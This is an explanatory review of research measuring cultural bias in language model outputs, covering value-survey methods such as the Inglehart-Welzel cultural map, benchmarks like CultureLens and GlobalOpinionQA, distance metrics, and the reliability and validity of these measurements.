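# Measuring cultural bias toward dominant norms in language model outputs

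## What counts as cultural bias in a language model?

Cultural bias in a language model is a systematic tendency for its outputs to fit some societies' values, knowledge or customs better than others'. People consult language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about careers, marriages and family quarrels. Societies handle these matters differently, and researchers have been trying to measure which societies' customs the models' answers follow.

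Jeripity Venkata (2026) wrote ten dilemmas for such a test in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* In one, the person asking feels no emotional connection to a match their family has found, who is educated, financially stable and from a respected home. The relatives say that feelings come later and have already started making plans. The prompt ends with "What should I do?" and, in its basic form, names no country.

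Suppose a chatbot replies that the decision belongs to the person alone, and then suggests ways to set limits with the family. That reply mentions no culture either, but it assumes that a marriage joins two individuals, that a missing spark is a good reason to refuse, and that the family's plans are pressure to resist. Where people think of marriage as an arrangement between households, all three assumptions are open to dispute. The opposite advice, to go ahead and let affection follow, assumes just as much. Jeripity Venkata put the dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used another language model to rate how strongly the advice stressed personal autonomy. Each model averaged between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5, though Jeripity Venkata concedes that the judge model may also favor autonomy.

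### How developers make a model, and what researchers compare it with

A developer first trains a base model by repeatedly adjusting its numerical weights so that, across a very large body of text, it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. The resulting model continues text the way its training text would have continued. Given the marriage dilemma, it might well produce more of the letter, or a string of replies in the style of an online forum.

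Instruction tuning then turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it further on example answers and on human ratings of answers, until it replies to the user. At this stage, somebody has to decide what a good reply to the marriage question looks like. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as layers: the text, the raters, the developer's written specification, the instructions of the company that deploys the model, and finally the conversation.

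To tell whether an answer fits one society better than another, researchers need to know what people in those societies think. They most often use the World Values Survey, which asks national samples in many countries the same questions about values. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. One item asks whether it is ever justifiable to claim government benefits to which one is not entitled. When researchers put that item to a model, the answer shows the model's own leaning if the prompt names no country, and how well the model predicts the views of a country's people if it names one. A model can do badly on one of these tests and well on the other.

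Much of this literature describes the bias as WEIRD, a term from psychology that stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) criticized behavioral scientists for making broad claims about humanity from samples drawn entirely from such societies. Their review of comparative studies found substantial variation between populations, with WEIRD subjects often at the extremes. Similarly, the worry about language models is that one population's answers may be standing in for everyone's. The label is a crude way to divide the world, though, since Japan fits every adjective except "Western".

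### Values, knowledge and portrayal

Researchers use "cultural bias" for at least three things that need different tests.

The marriage dilemma shows which values a model expresses by default, meaning when the prompt names no culture, country or identity. Researchers usually test these values by comparing the model's answers with those of people in various countries. Knowledge of a culture is separate, and researchers can test it with questions whose answers they can mark right or wrong, at least roughly, such as whether an Indonesian host opens a present in front of the guest.

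Portrayal is how a model depicts a culture when somebody asks about it. In *Cultural Authenticity*, van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) took free-text answers from people in nine countries about what matters most in their culture and sorted them into eleven facets, including cuisine, architecture and religious rituals. They then counted how often three models mentioned each facet when describing the same countries. An accurate description can still fail this test if it focuses on what tourists notice rather than on what people in the country said matters most.

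A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, built a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) called CultureLens, with 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. The Indonesian present is one of them, and the documented norm there is to set it aside and open it later. In one version of the test the model picks between two courses of action. In the other it writes advice freely, and two judge models decide whether the advice fits the norm. Human annotators agreed with those judges about 86% of the time. For Qwen-3.5-27B, the best of the three models on free advice, the share of answers that fit the norm was:

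| | Picks between two options | Writes advice freely |
|---|---|---|
| Country named | 87.3% | 74.5% |
| No country named | 75.9% | 51.9% |

The model does well on a knowledge test that names the country, recognizing the right behavior most of the time. When no country is named, its open-ended advice fits the norm only about half the time. The score drops about 13 points when the model must produce the behavior instead of recognizing it, and another 23 when the country is left out. A multiple-choice test that always names the country would not detect either drop.

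Knowing about a culture does not guarantee that a model will treat it with respect either. *AdaCultureSafe* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) pairs multiple-choice questions about some 4,800 cultural facts from 22 countries with deliberately offensive questions about the same facts, which a model ought to handle respectfully. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, scored 90% on knowledge of Afghanistan and 92% on Australia, but its respect scores were 51 and 72. For most of the models tested, knowing a fact was almost uncorrelated with answering respectfully about it. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split for taboos, which models often identify correctly but fail to observe.

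*CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes nine cultural capabilities that researchers try to measure or improve, including translation and the handling of images. A single score for "cultural bias" would average over capabilities that vary separately.

### Culture by proxy

Few of these studies say what they mean by culture. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 90 papers in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* and found that none explicitly defined it. Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google (2026) have since offered a serviceable definition in *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*. They define culture as what people make (such as food and clothes), how they behave (as in rituals and festivals), and what they believe, value and know.

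Researchers can't measure all of culture, so they measure a proxy, something countable that stands in for it. In the survey by Adilazuarda and colleagues, 37 papers used region as a proxy, 35 used language, and 17 used both. Researchers mostly studied emotions and values, which ready-made questionnaires made easier. The survey found no papers on kinship or on how people reckon time, although both differ a good deal between cultures.

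Later reviews suggest that the field has grown faster than its methods have changed. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, examined 57 papers and found that 36% used nationality as a proxy for culture, often with an apology in the limitations section. Chakraborty and colleagues reviewed more than 375 papers and found that dataset builders still rely more on coarse proxies than on established social science frameworks.

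Each proxy for culture distorts it differently. Language is a convenient proxy because it is easy to vary, but *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) concludes from over 50 papers that a model can be fluent in a language and still mishandle the norms of the people who speak it. Quizzes about food and etiquette tend to reduce culture to surface traits, a criticism that *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) makes after examining 20 benchmarks.

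Zhou and colleagues raise a more troubling objection. Many datasets consist of statements that a certain belief is widely accepted in a certain group. Researchers mined these statements from online text, which records what people say about the group. That Midwesterners call a fizzy drink "pop" is partly a fact and partly a stereotype, and text mining cannot easily separate the two. Anthropologists draw a related distinction between a thin description, which reports a group's behavior from outside, and a thick one, which includes the group's own explanation of it. The norms in CultureLens come from short country profiles in the Cultural Atlas, an Australian reference site. The 87.3% above is therefore a useful measure of agreement with thin descriptions, but it does not show that a model understands a country such as Indonesia.

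### Distance from whom?

With a proxy in hand, one can state bias as an uneven distance from reference populations. Write $m$ for the spread of a model's answers to a question, $p_A$ for the spread of answers in population A, and $d$ for some measure of distance between the two. The model's bias toward A over B on that question is

$$d(m, p_B) - d(m, p_A).$$

Suppose 90% of people in population A and 30% in population B answer yes to a question. A model that answers yes 80% of the time is 10 points from A and 50 from B, so it has a bias of 40 points toward A. A model that answers yes 60% of the time is 30 points from each, so it has no bias toward either but matches both poorly. Bias is therefore different from cultural alignment, which measures how close a model's answers are to those of one population.

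If 10% of a third population, C, answer yes, no percentage is equally far from 90, 30 and 10. Some unevenness is therefore unavoidable when three populations disagree on a yes-or-no question. The sign of bias is unevenness that consistently favors the same populations over many questions. When the prompts in CultureLens named no country, a low average score was unsurprising, because no model could satisfy 75 countries with conflicting norms. But in all three models that Arif and colleagues tested, the advice fitted the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 points better than those of the other countries. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points.

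The definition can't be applied until someone picks the reference populations. Murray-Rust and colleagues remark that bias is always relative to something, even when the reference is left unstated, and they cite a review in which 82% of 189 papers on AI bias gave no working definition of it. Naming a country is not enough either. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Their estimates of a community's values changed when they included only some of its subgroups. Abstract questionnaires also poorly predicted which values people put first in a concrete situation, so a model could match a country's survey answers and still give advice that people there would find odd.

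The reference figures can also be wrong. Jeripity Venkata reports that the three chatbots were more individualist than people in most of the ten countries studied, by 0.76 points on average on a five-point scale. Several of the national figures used in that comparison are exactly 1.00 or 5.00, which the study explains as the floor and ceiling of the survey items. A national average can only reach the end of a scale if every respondent gave the same extreme answer, and it is hard to believe that all Nigerian or Japanese respondents did so on divorce. The size of the gap is therefore doubtful, but the autonomy ratings do not depend on those figures.

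A large distance also does not prove that an answer is bad. The person in the marriage dilemma has already said that they feel nothing for the match, and their country's average opinion is a weak guide to what they need. Someone may also hold that nobody should marry under pressure, whatever the local majority thinks, and measuring distances between populations cannot settle whether that moral standard is right.

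### Could an answer be neutral?

For some questions, yes. Dev and colleagues separate culturally agnostic prompts, such as one asking for the boiling point of water in Fahrenheit, from culturally laden ones, such as one asking for a typical breakfast dish. (Even the boiling point comes in a unit that few countries outside the United States use.)

The breakfast question is harder. A model can name one dish, list several, or ask where the user lives. Dev and colleagues want it to acknowledge the ambiguity, which seems right, though any list has to leave out most of the world's breakfasts. Legal questions are harder still. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) examines which country's legal and administrative rules a chatbot supplies when the user names no country. A question about a rental deposit, for example, often has no definite answer without a specified jurisdiction.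 Model outputs can reflect particular cultures even when the prompt mentions none. For *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (2026), researchers showed three models street photographs under a neutral prompt and under seven regional framings. The responses to the neutral prompt were closer to those under the European and North American framings than to the rest.

Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* that survey-style tests presuppose bias, because they match every answer to the nearest culture and don't allow for "none". They let judge models rate an answer as unbiased instead. Eight judges rated the same answers by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to 100 English questions about customs and daily life. The share rated unbiased ranged from 10% to 99% depending on the judge. Since the answers were identical,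 this spread comes entirely from the judges. A "no bias" option is worth adding, but no current judge's use of it deserves much trust.

Murray-Rust and colleagues accept the term "bias" for systems that make decisions, where a law or a benchmark can supply the standard. For what language models write, they prefer "positionality", because they hold that every output comes from some position and that the useful question is which one. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) argues that evaluation is never culturally neutral either. Even if all of this is right, we can still measure whether a model's answers are closer to some populations' than to others', because that comparison doesn't need a neutral point. Answers that take a cultural position also differ in how openly they do so. A reply to the marriage dilemma could mention that families disagree about who decides such things, and ask how the writer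 sees it. That reply would still take a position, but one the writer can see and object to.

### Dominance is relative

Dominant norms are the values and customs of the groups with the most influence in a setting. Worldwide, these groups are usually Western countries. Within one country, they are usually the majority, which may have little influence abroad. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) reports on more than 7,200 stories about weddings and other life events in India, generated by GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The stories overrepresented the dominant religious and caste groups far beyond their share in the census, even when the prompts encouraged variety. None of those groups belongs to the English-speaking default that CultureLens detects.

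Tuning a model toward India's survey averages would make it less Western, but might bring it no closer to the Santal or the Gond, two of India's Indigenous peoples, and could even move it further from them. Most existing tests would miss this. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a review of 105 cultural benchmarks, which found that 97.1% focused on the majority. Australia, Canada and New Zealand are among the five countries whose norms the models in CultureLens fit best by default, but a score for a whole country cannot show how well the same advice would suit Aboriginal, First Nations or Māori people there.

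## Which societies' values do models express in surveys?

Most researchers who study this question have language models answer questionnaires written for people. The best-known method uses a model's answers to ten World Values Survey questions to place it on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, a chart that shows each surveyed country as a point. The closer a country is to the model on the map, the more similar its people's answers are to the model's, at least on those ten questions.

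### From ten answers to a point on the map

The map is named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who picked the questions to capture the main ways values differ between countries. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which emphasize tolerance, participation and quality of life. Its vertical axis runs from traditional values, centered on religion, authority and family, to secular-rational values. Each axis has five questions.

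| Axis | Question | Answer that moves the point right or up |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | How happy are you? | Very happy |
| | Can you trust most people? | Yes |
| | Have you signed a petition? | Yes |
| | Is homosexuality justifiable? | Always |
| | Which two of four national goals matter most? | Free speech and more say in government, over order and stable prices |
| Vertical | How important is God in your life? | Not at all |
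| | Is abortion justifiable? | Always |
| | How proud are you of your nationality? | Not at all |
| | Would greater respect for authority be good? | No, bad |
| | Which qualities should children learn at home? | Independence and determination, over faith and obedience |

Most later work follows the pattern set by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. Their prompt began "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", then gave the question and its scale and told the model to reply with only the answer. The model needs a role like this because the survey is written for people, with questions on topics such as pride in one's nationality. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, so Tao and colleagues wrote ten versions of the opening ("a typical person", "a world citizen" and so on) and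 averaged the resulting positions.

The researchers then convert each answer to a number and standardize it by subtracting the average human answer and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If people's answers on abortion averaged 4 with a standard deviation of 3, a model's answer of 7 would become +1.

Ten standardized numbers still have to become two coordinates. The weights for this come from principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted sums along which people's answers vary most. Tao and colleagues computed the weights from 393,536 responses to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, and then applied the same weights to the models. If $z_i$ is the standardized answer to question $i$, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are its weights on the two axes, the model's position is

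$$x = 1.81\sum_i a_i z_i + 0.38, \qquad y = 1.61\sum_i b_i z_i - 0.01.$$

The constants only stretch and shift the result to fit the published map. Cultural distance is then ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between model $m$ and country $c$:

$$d = \sqrt{(x_m - x_c)^2 + (y_m - y_c)^2}.$$

A model three units to the right of a country and one unit above it is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, units away.

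The two axes capture 39% of the variation in people's answers, so a model and a country can occupy the same point and still differ on particular questions. For example, a high score on trust can make up for a low one on happiness.

### Five GPT models and the Finland problem

Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models, released between 2020 and 2024, on a map of cultural values with 107 countries and territories. All five fell on the self-expression side, near the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and farthest from Jordan, at 4.10, with Libya and Ghana almost as far. The models differed in how secular or traditional they were, with no consistent trend from older to newer models.

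The same study tested cultural prompting, in which the prompt opens by telling the model to answer as a person from a named country, such as "an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand". The table gives each model's average distance from the 107 places, before and after cultural prompting.

| Model | No country named | Country named | Share of places that came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
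| GPT-3 (one wording only) | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

Cultural prompting brought GPT-4o much closer to Jordan, cutting the distance between them from 4.10 to 0.36. But when GPT-4o was told to answer as a Finn, its distance from Finland grew from 0.20 to 2.43. Andorra, Luxembourg and Switzerland were also close to the model by default, and cultural prompting left it more than two units away from each.

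Some loss was to be expected, since a model that starts 0.20 from its target has almost no room to improve. But 2.43 is well above GPT-4o's average of 1.57 across all countries. For the distance to grow from 0.20 to 2.43, naming Finland must have moved the model's answers by at least 2.23 units, when a move of 0.20 would have reached the target.

This suggests that GPT-4o's default answers resembled those of Finns without drawing on an accurate picture of Finns. If the model could predict Finns' answers well, naming Finland would have changed its own answers little. Expressing a population's values and predicting them seem to be separate abilities. Tao and colleagues don't explain the error, but one plausible guess is that naming a nationality prompts the model to produce a caricature of it. The problem isn't limited to Europe, since the distance for Taiwan, the fifth-worst case, rose from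 2.40 to 3.94.

### The model as a sixty-sixth country

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared OpenAI's GPT with 94,278 people from 65 nations on 262 survey variables. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from the model so that they could treat it as another country. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, New Zealand, Britain and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest.

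Their main result is that the farther a society is culturally from the United States, the less its people answer like GPT. For each nation, they computed how well GPT's answers correlated with the national averages over all the variables. They then compared this measure of resemblance with an existing index of cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 of the nations. The correlation between resemblance and distance was −0.70, so distance accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance (0.70² = 0.49).

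Resemblance to GPT correlated even more strongly, at 0.85, with both income per person and the United Nations' Human Development Index. On these figures, "rich" is at least as accurate as "Western" in describing the populations that GPT resembles.

Atari and colleagues also gave GPT a cognitive psychology task that involves pairing two of three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard". People in WEIRD societies tend to pair the two in the same category (hair and beard), while people elsewhere more often pair the two linked by use (hair and shampoo). GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

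A model's survey answers can be nearest to those of the United States and still be unlike them. When Atari and colleagues broke the survey answers into components, GPT fell among Western countries on the two largest but was an outlier from every human population on the third and fourth. Atari said in a conversation with MacAndrew (2026), published as *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, that the team had since repeated the analysis with newer models, and with the questions in Spanish, and that the results had hardly changed.

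### Comparing whole distributions

A country's point on the map is an average, which can hide how much its people disagree. Suppose half of one country's people rate abortion 1 out of 10 and the other half rate it 10, while in a second country half rate it 5 and half rate it 6. Both countries average 5.5, but the first is sharply divided and the second isn't, and they have no answers in common.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic compared the full spread of answers, rather than averages, in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). They assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 of them from the World Values Survey and the rest from the Pew Research Center's international polls. For each question, they compared the probability that one of the company's models gave each option with the share of people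 in each country who chose it.

Their similarity score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. To compute that distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$, first take their midpoint, $M = (P+Q)/2$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of how far each distribution departs from the midpoint,

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac12\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i},$$

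and the distance is its square root. Suppose a model answers yes with probability 70% and no with 30%, while a country's people split 30% to 70%. The midpoint is 50/50. Each of the two sums then comes to

$$0.7\log_2\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3\log_2\frac{0.3}{0.5} \approx 0.119,$$

so the divergence is 0.119 bits, the distance is 0.345 and the similarity is 0.655. Identical distributions score 1. Distributions with no answer in common, like those of the two imaginary countries above, score 0. Averaging the similarity over all questions gives one score for each country.

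The similarity score penalizes certainty, sometimes more than it penalizes favoring the minority's answer. A model that always says yes scores only 0.589 against a country where 70% say yes, lower than the 0.655 for the model that mostly said no. The score also ignores the order of the options, so on a ten-point scale, 9 and 10 count as no more alike than 1 and 10.

One survey question asked people to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. Durmus and colleagues found that the model gave the strong economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. The model favored the same answer as most Americans but did not reflect how divided Americans were. Durmus and colleagues note that training on human ratings tends to make models favor one answer this heavily. Part of any gap between an assistant's answers and a country's may therefore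 have nothing to do with culture.

By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked how someone from China or Russia would respond, the model gave answers that were closest overall to those of people in that country. Its answers to questions asked in Russian were still closer to American and Canadian opinion than to Russian opinion.

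The distributions also showed that the improvement from naming a country could consist of caricature. Durmus and colleagues asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Russians call it unacceptable and 42% acceptable. When told to answer as a Russian would, the model put 73.9% on unacceptable and 0.5% on acceptable, citing traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality. This example makes caricature a more credible explanation for GPT-4o's answers as a Finn, too.

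### Models of 2026

The default lean persists in newer models. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map procedure with twelve models. Every model they could place fell in the self-expression half, although they doubt how precisely a given model can be placed. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese-made models too. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten models in eleven languages, using 63 items from the World Values Survey and a second values questionnaire. All ten leaned toward the same four countries in the dataset: the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Naming a culture in the prompt brought answers closer to that culture than switching the prompt's language did, and doing both was no better than naming the culture in English.

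The change is in how well models place a country once somebody names it. In the most recent test, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, September 2026) put the ten questions to Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5.5 for 40 countries. It asked each model what percentage of a population would choose each option, rather than for a single answer. It also scaled the map differently, so its distances are much smaller numbers than those of Tao and colleagues. On this scale, the average country sits 0.40 from the center.

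When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were an average distance of 0.49 to 0.62 from the surveyed countries. A point fixed at the center would have been closer, so the population these models describe when no country is named is not a typical one. Naming the country reduced the average error to 0.153 for Gemini, 0.177 for Claude, 0.193 for GPT and 0.238 for Qwen. These are reductions of 61% to 71%, compared with an earlier 35% for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure comes from different prompts and a different set of countries, but the improvement looks too large to be an artifact of that.

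The remaining errors do not divide neatly between Western and non-Western countries. The models placed Iran most accurately, with an average error of 0.09, and Thailand least accurately, at 0.40. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the bottom five. Three of the four models still placed countries too far toward self-expression, Qwen most of all, but Gemini did not. Finland, Andorra, Luxembourg and Switzerland were not among the 40 countries, so it remains open whether newer models still misplace the societies their defaults most resemble.

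Daryani and colleagues were mainly interested in change over time, where the models did worse. The survey that best matched Claude's placement of a country was on average seven years older than the latest one, and for Gemini it was four and a half years older. Since the latest surveys are at least three years old, Claude's placement of a country is typically about a decade or more out of date. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced between 45% and 68% of the movement. Stating the year of the latest survey in the prompt hardly improved the placements.

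Results also depend on how the prompt mentions the country. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 101 World Values Survey questions, measuring the gap between its answers and the human distribution on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible). The gap was 0.343 for the model's ordinary English answers, 0.336 when it was told that the user came from a country, 0.313 when it was told to answer as a person from there, and 0.270 when it was asked to predict how such a person would answer. Prediction also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, but made no real difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tao and colleagues had used the role-playing version, so some of the error they found may come from the role play rather than the model's knowledge.

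These gains are much smaller than those on the map. One reason is that each model gave a single answer per question and condition, which can't match the range of opinion in a divided country. If a country is split 70 to 30, even the best answer leaves a gap of 0.3. Another reason is that the 101 questions cover more topics. The models improved most on religion, gender roles and attitudes to work, and least on democracy and trust in institutions. The ten map questions focus heavily on religion and sexual morality, topics on which countries have well-known reputations, so success on the map may overstate how well a model can reproduce a country's views in general.

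Models' answers stay close to their defaults when they are asked to take on an occupation rather than a nationality. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer the ten questions as people in 234 occupations. The answers for most occupations fell on the self-expression side, clustering most densely around Protestant Europe. Those for police officers, judges and pastors were among the farthest from that cluster, but even they were generally not close to the African-Islamic countries. A user who asks for a nurse's or an accountant's view is therefore likely to get a Western-leaning one.

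### Is closeness to Western values a fault?

Few people would want to change some of the answers that put models near Western countries. When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, GPT-3.5 chose "never", as did 91% of respondents in New Zealand but only 23% in Tajikistan. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) argues from such cases that a Western lean is not always harmful, and that reducing it could make models more likely to repeat discriminatory beliefs.

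One study put World Values Survey questions to five older models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3 gave the answers most like those of people in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries, while Qwen and BLOOM, a multilingual model trained on 46 languages, gave the least similar answers. Three judge models then decided, by majority vote, whether each answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. On a sample of 150 answers, the judges agreed with the researchers' final labels 91% of the time. The judges counted 11.9% of GPT-4's answers as violations, compared with 13.9% for GPT-3.5, 14.0% for Qwen, 14.7% for Llama-3 and 15.6% for BLOOM. Llama-3 and BLOOM, for instance, agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man.

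The figures only weakly support the conclusion. Zhou and colleagues write that the less WEIRD models were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights, but that is true only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD of the five models, did not do noticeably better than Qwen, and it did worse under the ASEAN Human Rights Declaration, with a violation rate of 16.7% against Qwen's 13.7%. GPT-4 was also the most capable of the five, which alone could explain its lead.

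Some of the violations are doubtful too. One survey question asks how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in the country's elections. When GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", the judges counted the answer as a violation of political rights, although someone who reports that an election was unfair is not endorsing the unfairness.

*UDHRBench* (2026), a later benchmark built on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, measures respect for rights directly. It found that four newer models rarely produced outright violations, but that some answers reached objectionable conclusions through neutral-sounding reasoning. When asked whether police should patrol some neighborhoods more heavily on the basis of crime statistics, all four models treated it as a sensible use of resources and did not mention discriminatory policing. Whether that answer violates the Declaration is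 debatable. But if such reasoning can introduce discrimination, a model's closeness to New Zealand on a values survey does little to prevent it.

The objection is persuasive for only some survey questions. Equal rights can support a case for tolerance of homosexuality. But human rights do not depend on whether a model says that God is unimportant, that most people can be trusted or that national pride is a bad thing, and these answers also help to place it near Northern Europe. Human rights are also not exclusively Western. African, Asian and Latin American states backed the Universal Declaration in 1948, and the African Charter adds rights that belong to peoples collectively. A developer who wants a model to respect rights can train it on those principles directly. Durmus and colleagues' model had some training of this kind, with principles drawn partly from the Universal Declaration, but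 it still leaned toward American opinion on the survey as a whole.

The objection is also limited to the values a model endorses and doesn't cover its predictions of other people's values. A model can correctly estimate how many people in Tajikistan would call wife-beating unjustifiable without excusing it, and an aid worker planning a campaign against domestic violence there would need that estimate to be accurate.

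## How reliable are the survey results?

Tao and colleagues measured GPT-4o's distance from Finland on the cultural map as 0.20. Two decimal places are meaningful only if the model's position stays roughly the same when someone repeats the test with slightly different instructions. Psychologists call this agreement between repeated measurements reliability. Validity is the further requirement that a test measure what its users think it measures.

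A test can be reliable without being valid. Qwen2.5-3B, a small Chinese model, never changed its answer to nine of the ten map questions, no matter how researchers reworded the instructions. That consistency doesn't show that its answers are related to how it would treat a user who asks for advice about an abortion. An unreliable test can't be valid, though, because it gives no settled answer to interpret.

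The validity of value surveys is hard to establish even when people answer them. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) describes a continuing debate over whether these surveys can accurately compare cultures. Reliability is easier to check, and most checks on language models have found it to be poor.

### Reversing the options

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) identified three assumptions behind survey studies of models. Stability means that a model's closeness to a culture doesn't depend on trivial details of the test. Extrapolability means that closeness on a few issues predicts closeness on others. Steerability means that a prompt can make the model answer as people from a given culture do. Khan and colleagues tested all three assumptions on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, which were leading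 models at the start of 2025.

To test whether models' answers were stable, Khan and colleagues took 180 four-option questions from Durmus and colleagues' GlobalOpinionQA dataset and changed only the presentation. In one comparison, they reversed the order of the options, so a question about the importance of religion ran either from "very important" to "not at all important" or the opposite way. In another, the model replied with either an option's number or its text. They rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and compared the shifts with the differences between 15 countries, which had a standard deviation of 0.114. The changes in presentation often moved the models' answers by more than that.

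This is a demanding standard, because 0.114 is about a third of the 0.33 gap between neighboring options on the rescaled answers. But these studies are meant to detect differences between countries, and a method that can't detect them isn't much use for that purpose.

The order of the options seems to affect models' answers far more than the wording of the prompt. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) varied the prompts for factual questions and for value questions, including some from the World Values Survey, and measured how often models from four families gave their most common answer. On value questions, the figure was 93% when the researchers replaced some words with near-synonyms, 89% when they rephrased the instruction, and 33% when they shuffled the options. The last figure is surprisingly low, and the figure for factual questions was only 49%,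 so I would trust the ranking of the three changes more than the exact numbers.

People are sensitive to such details too. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) collected over 167,000 simulated answers from nine models and found response biases resembling those in human surveys (*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*).

Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings, which addresses the smaller problem, but they did not vary the order of the options. Order could substantially affect a model's position on the map. For three of the five questions on the horizontal axis (happiness, trust and petitions), the self-expression answer comes first. A model that tends to pick the first option would shift toward the self-expression side for reasons unrelated to values, and one that tends to pick the last would shift away from it.

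Khan and colleagues also tried a less direct test, in which models rated 600 pairs of cover letters. The letters in each pair had the same content but different cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking for reasons, changing the number of points on the scale and changing the model's role each shifted the ratings on some dimensions. However, changing the role also changed relevant context, because the prompt placed the hiring manager at an organization "focused on improvement and progress" but gave the job applicant and the career coach no such employer. A manager there might reasonably prefer a letter with a long-term outlook, and the role made the most difference to ratings on long-term orientation.

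### From a few dimensions to a whole culture

The second test used a survey by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who described national cultures on six dimensions, including individualism and power distance (the degree to which people accept unequal power). Khan and colleagues divided 65 countries among the five models and had each model answer as a typical person from each of its countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using every smaller set of dimensions, and measured how closely the groupings matched.

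Groupings based on only a few of the six dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance. With more dimensions, agreement rose above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings. Part of that rise is automatic, because a grouping that uses five dimensions shares most of its data with the full one.

The human data showed much the same pattern. The result is therefore a reason to avoid judging any culture by one or two dimensions, not evidence that models are less coherent than people. The same caution applies to the cultural map, which has two axes.

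### Answering as someone from elsewhere

To test steerability, Khan and colleagues told the models to answer the GlobalOpinionQA questions as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. The models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. They then used software that searches for better prompts, trained on half of the questions and their human answers. The ratio fell to 1.94, which means that one country's answers were still, on average, a better guide to another's than the models' answers were.

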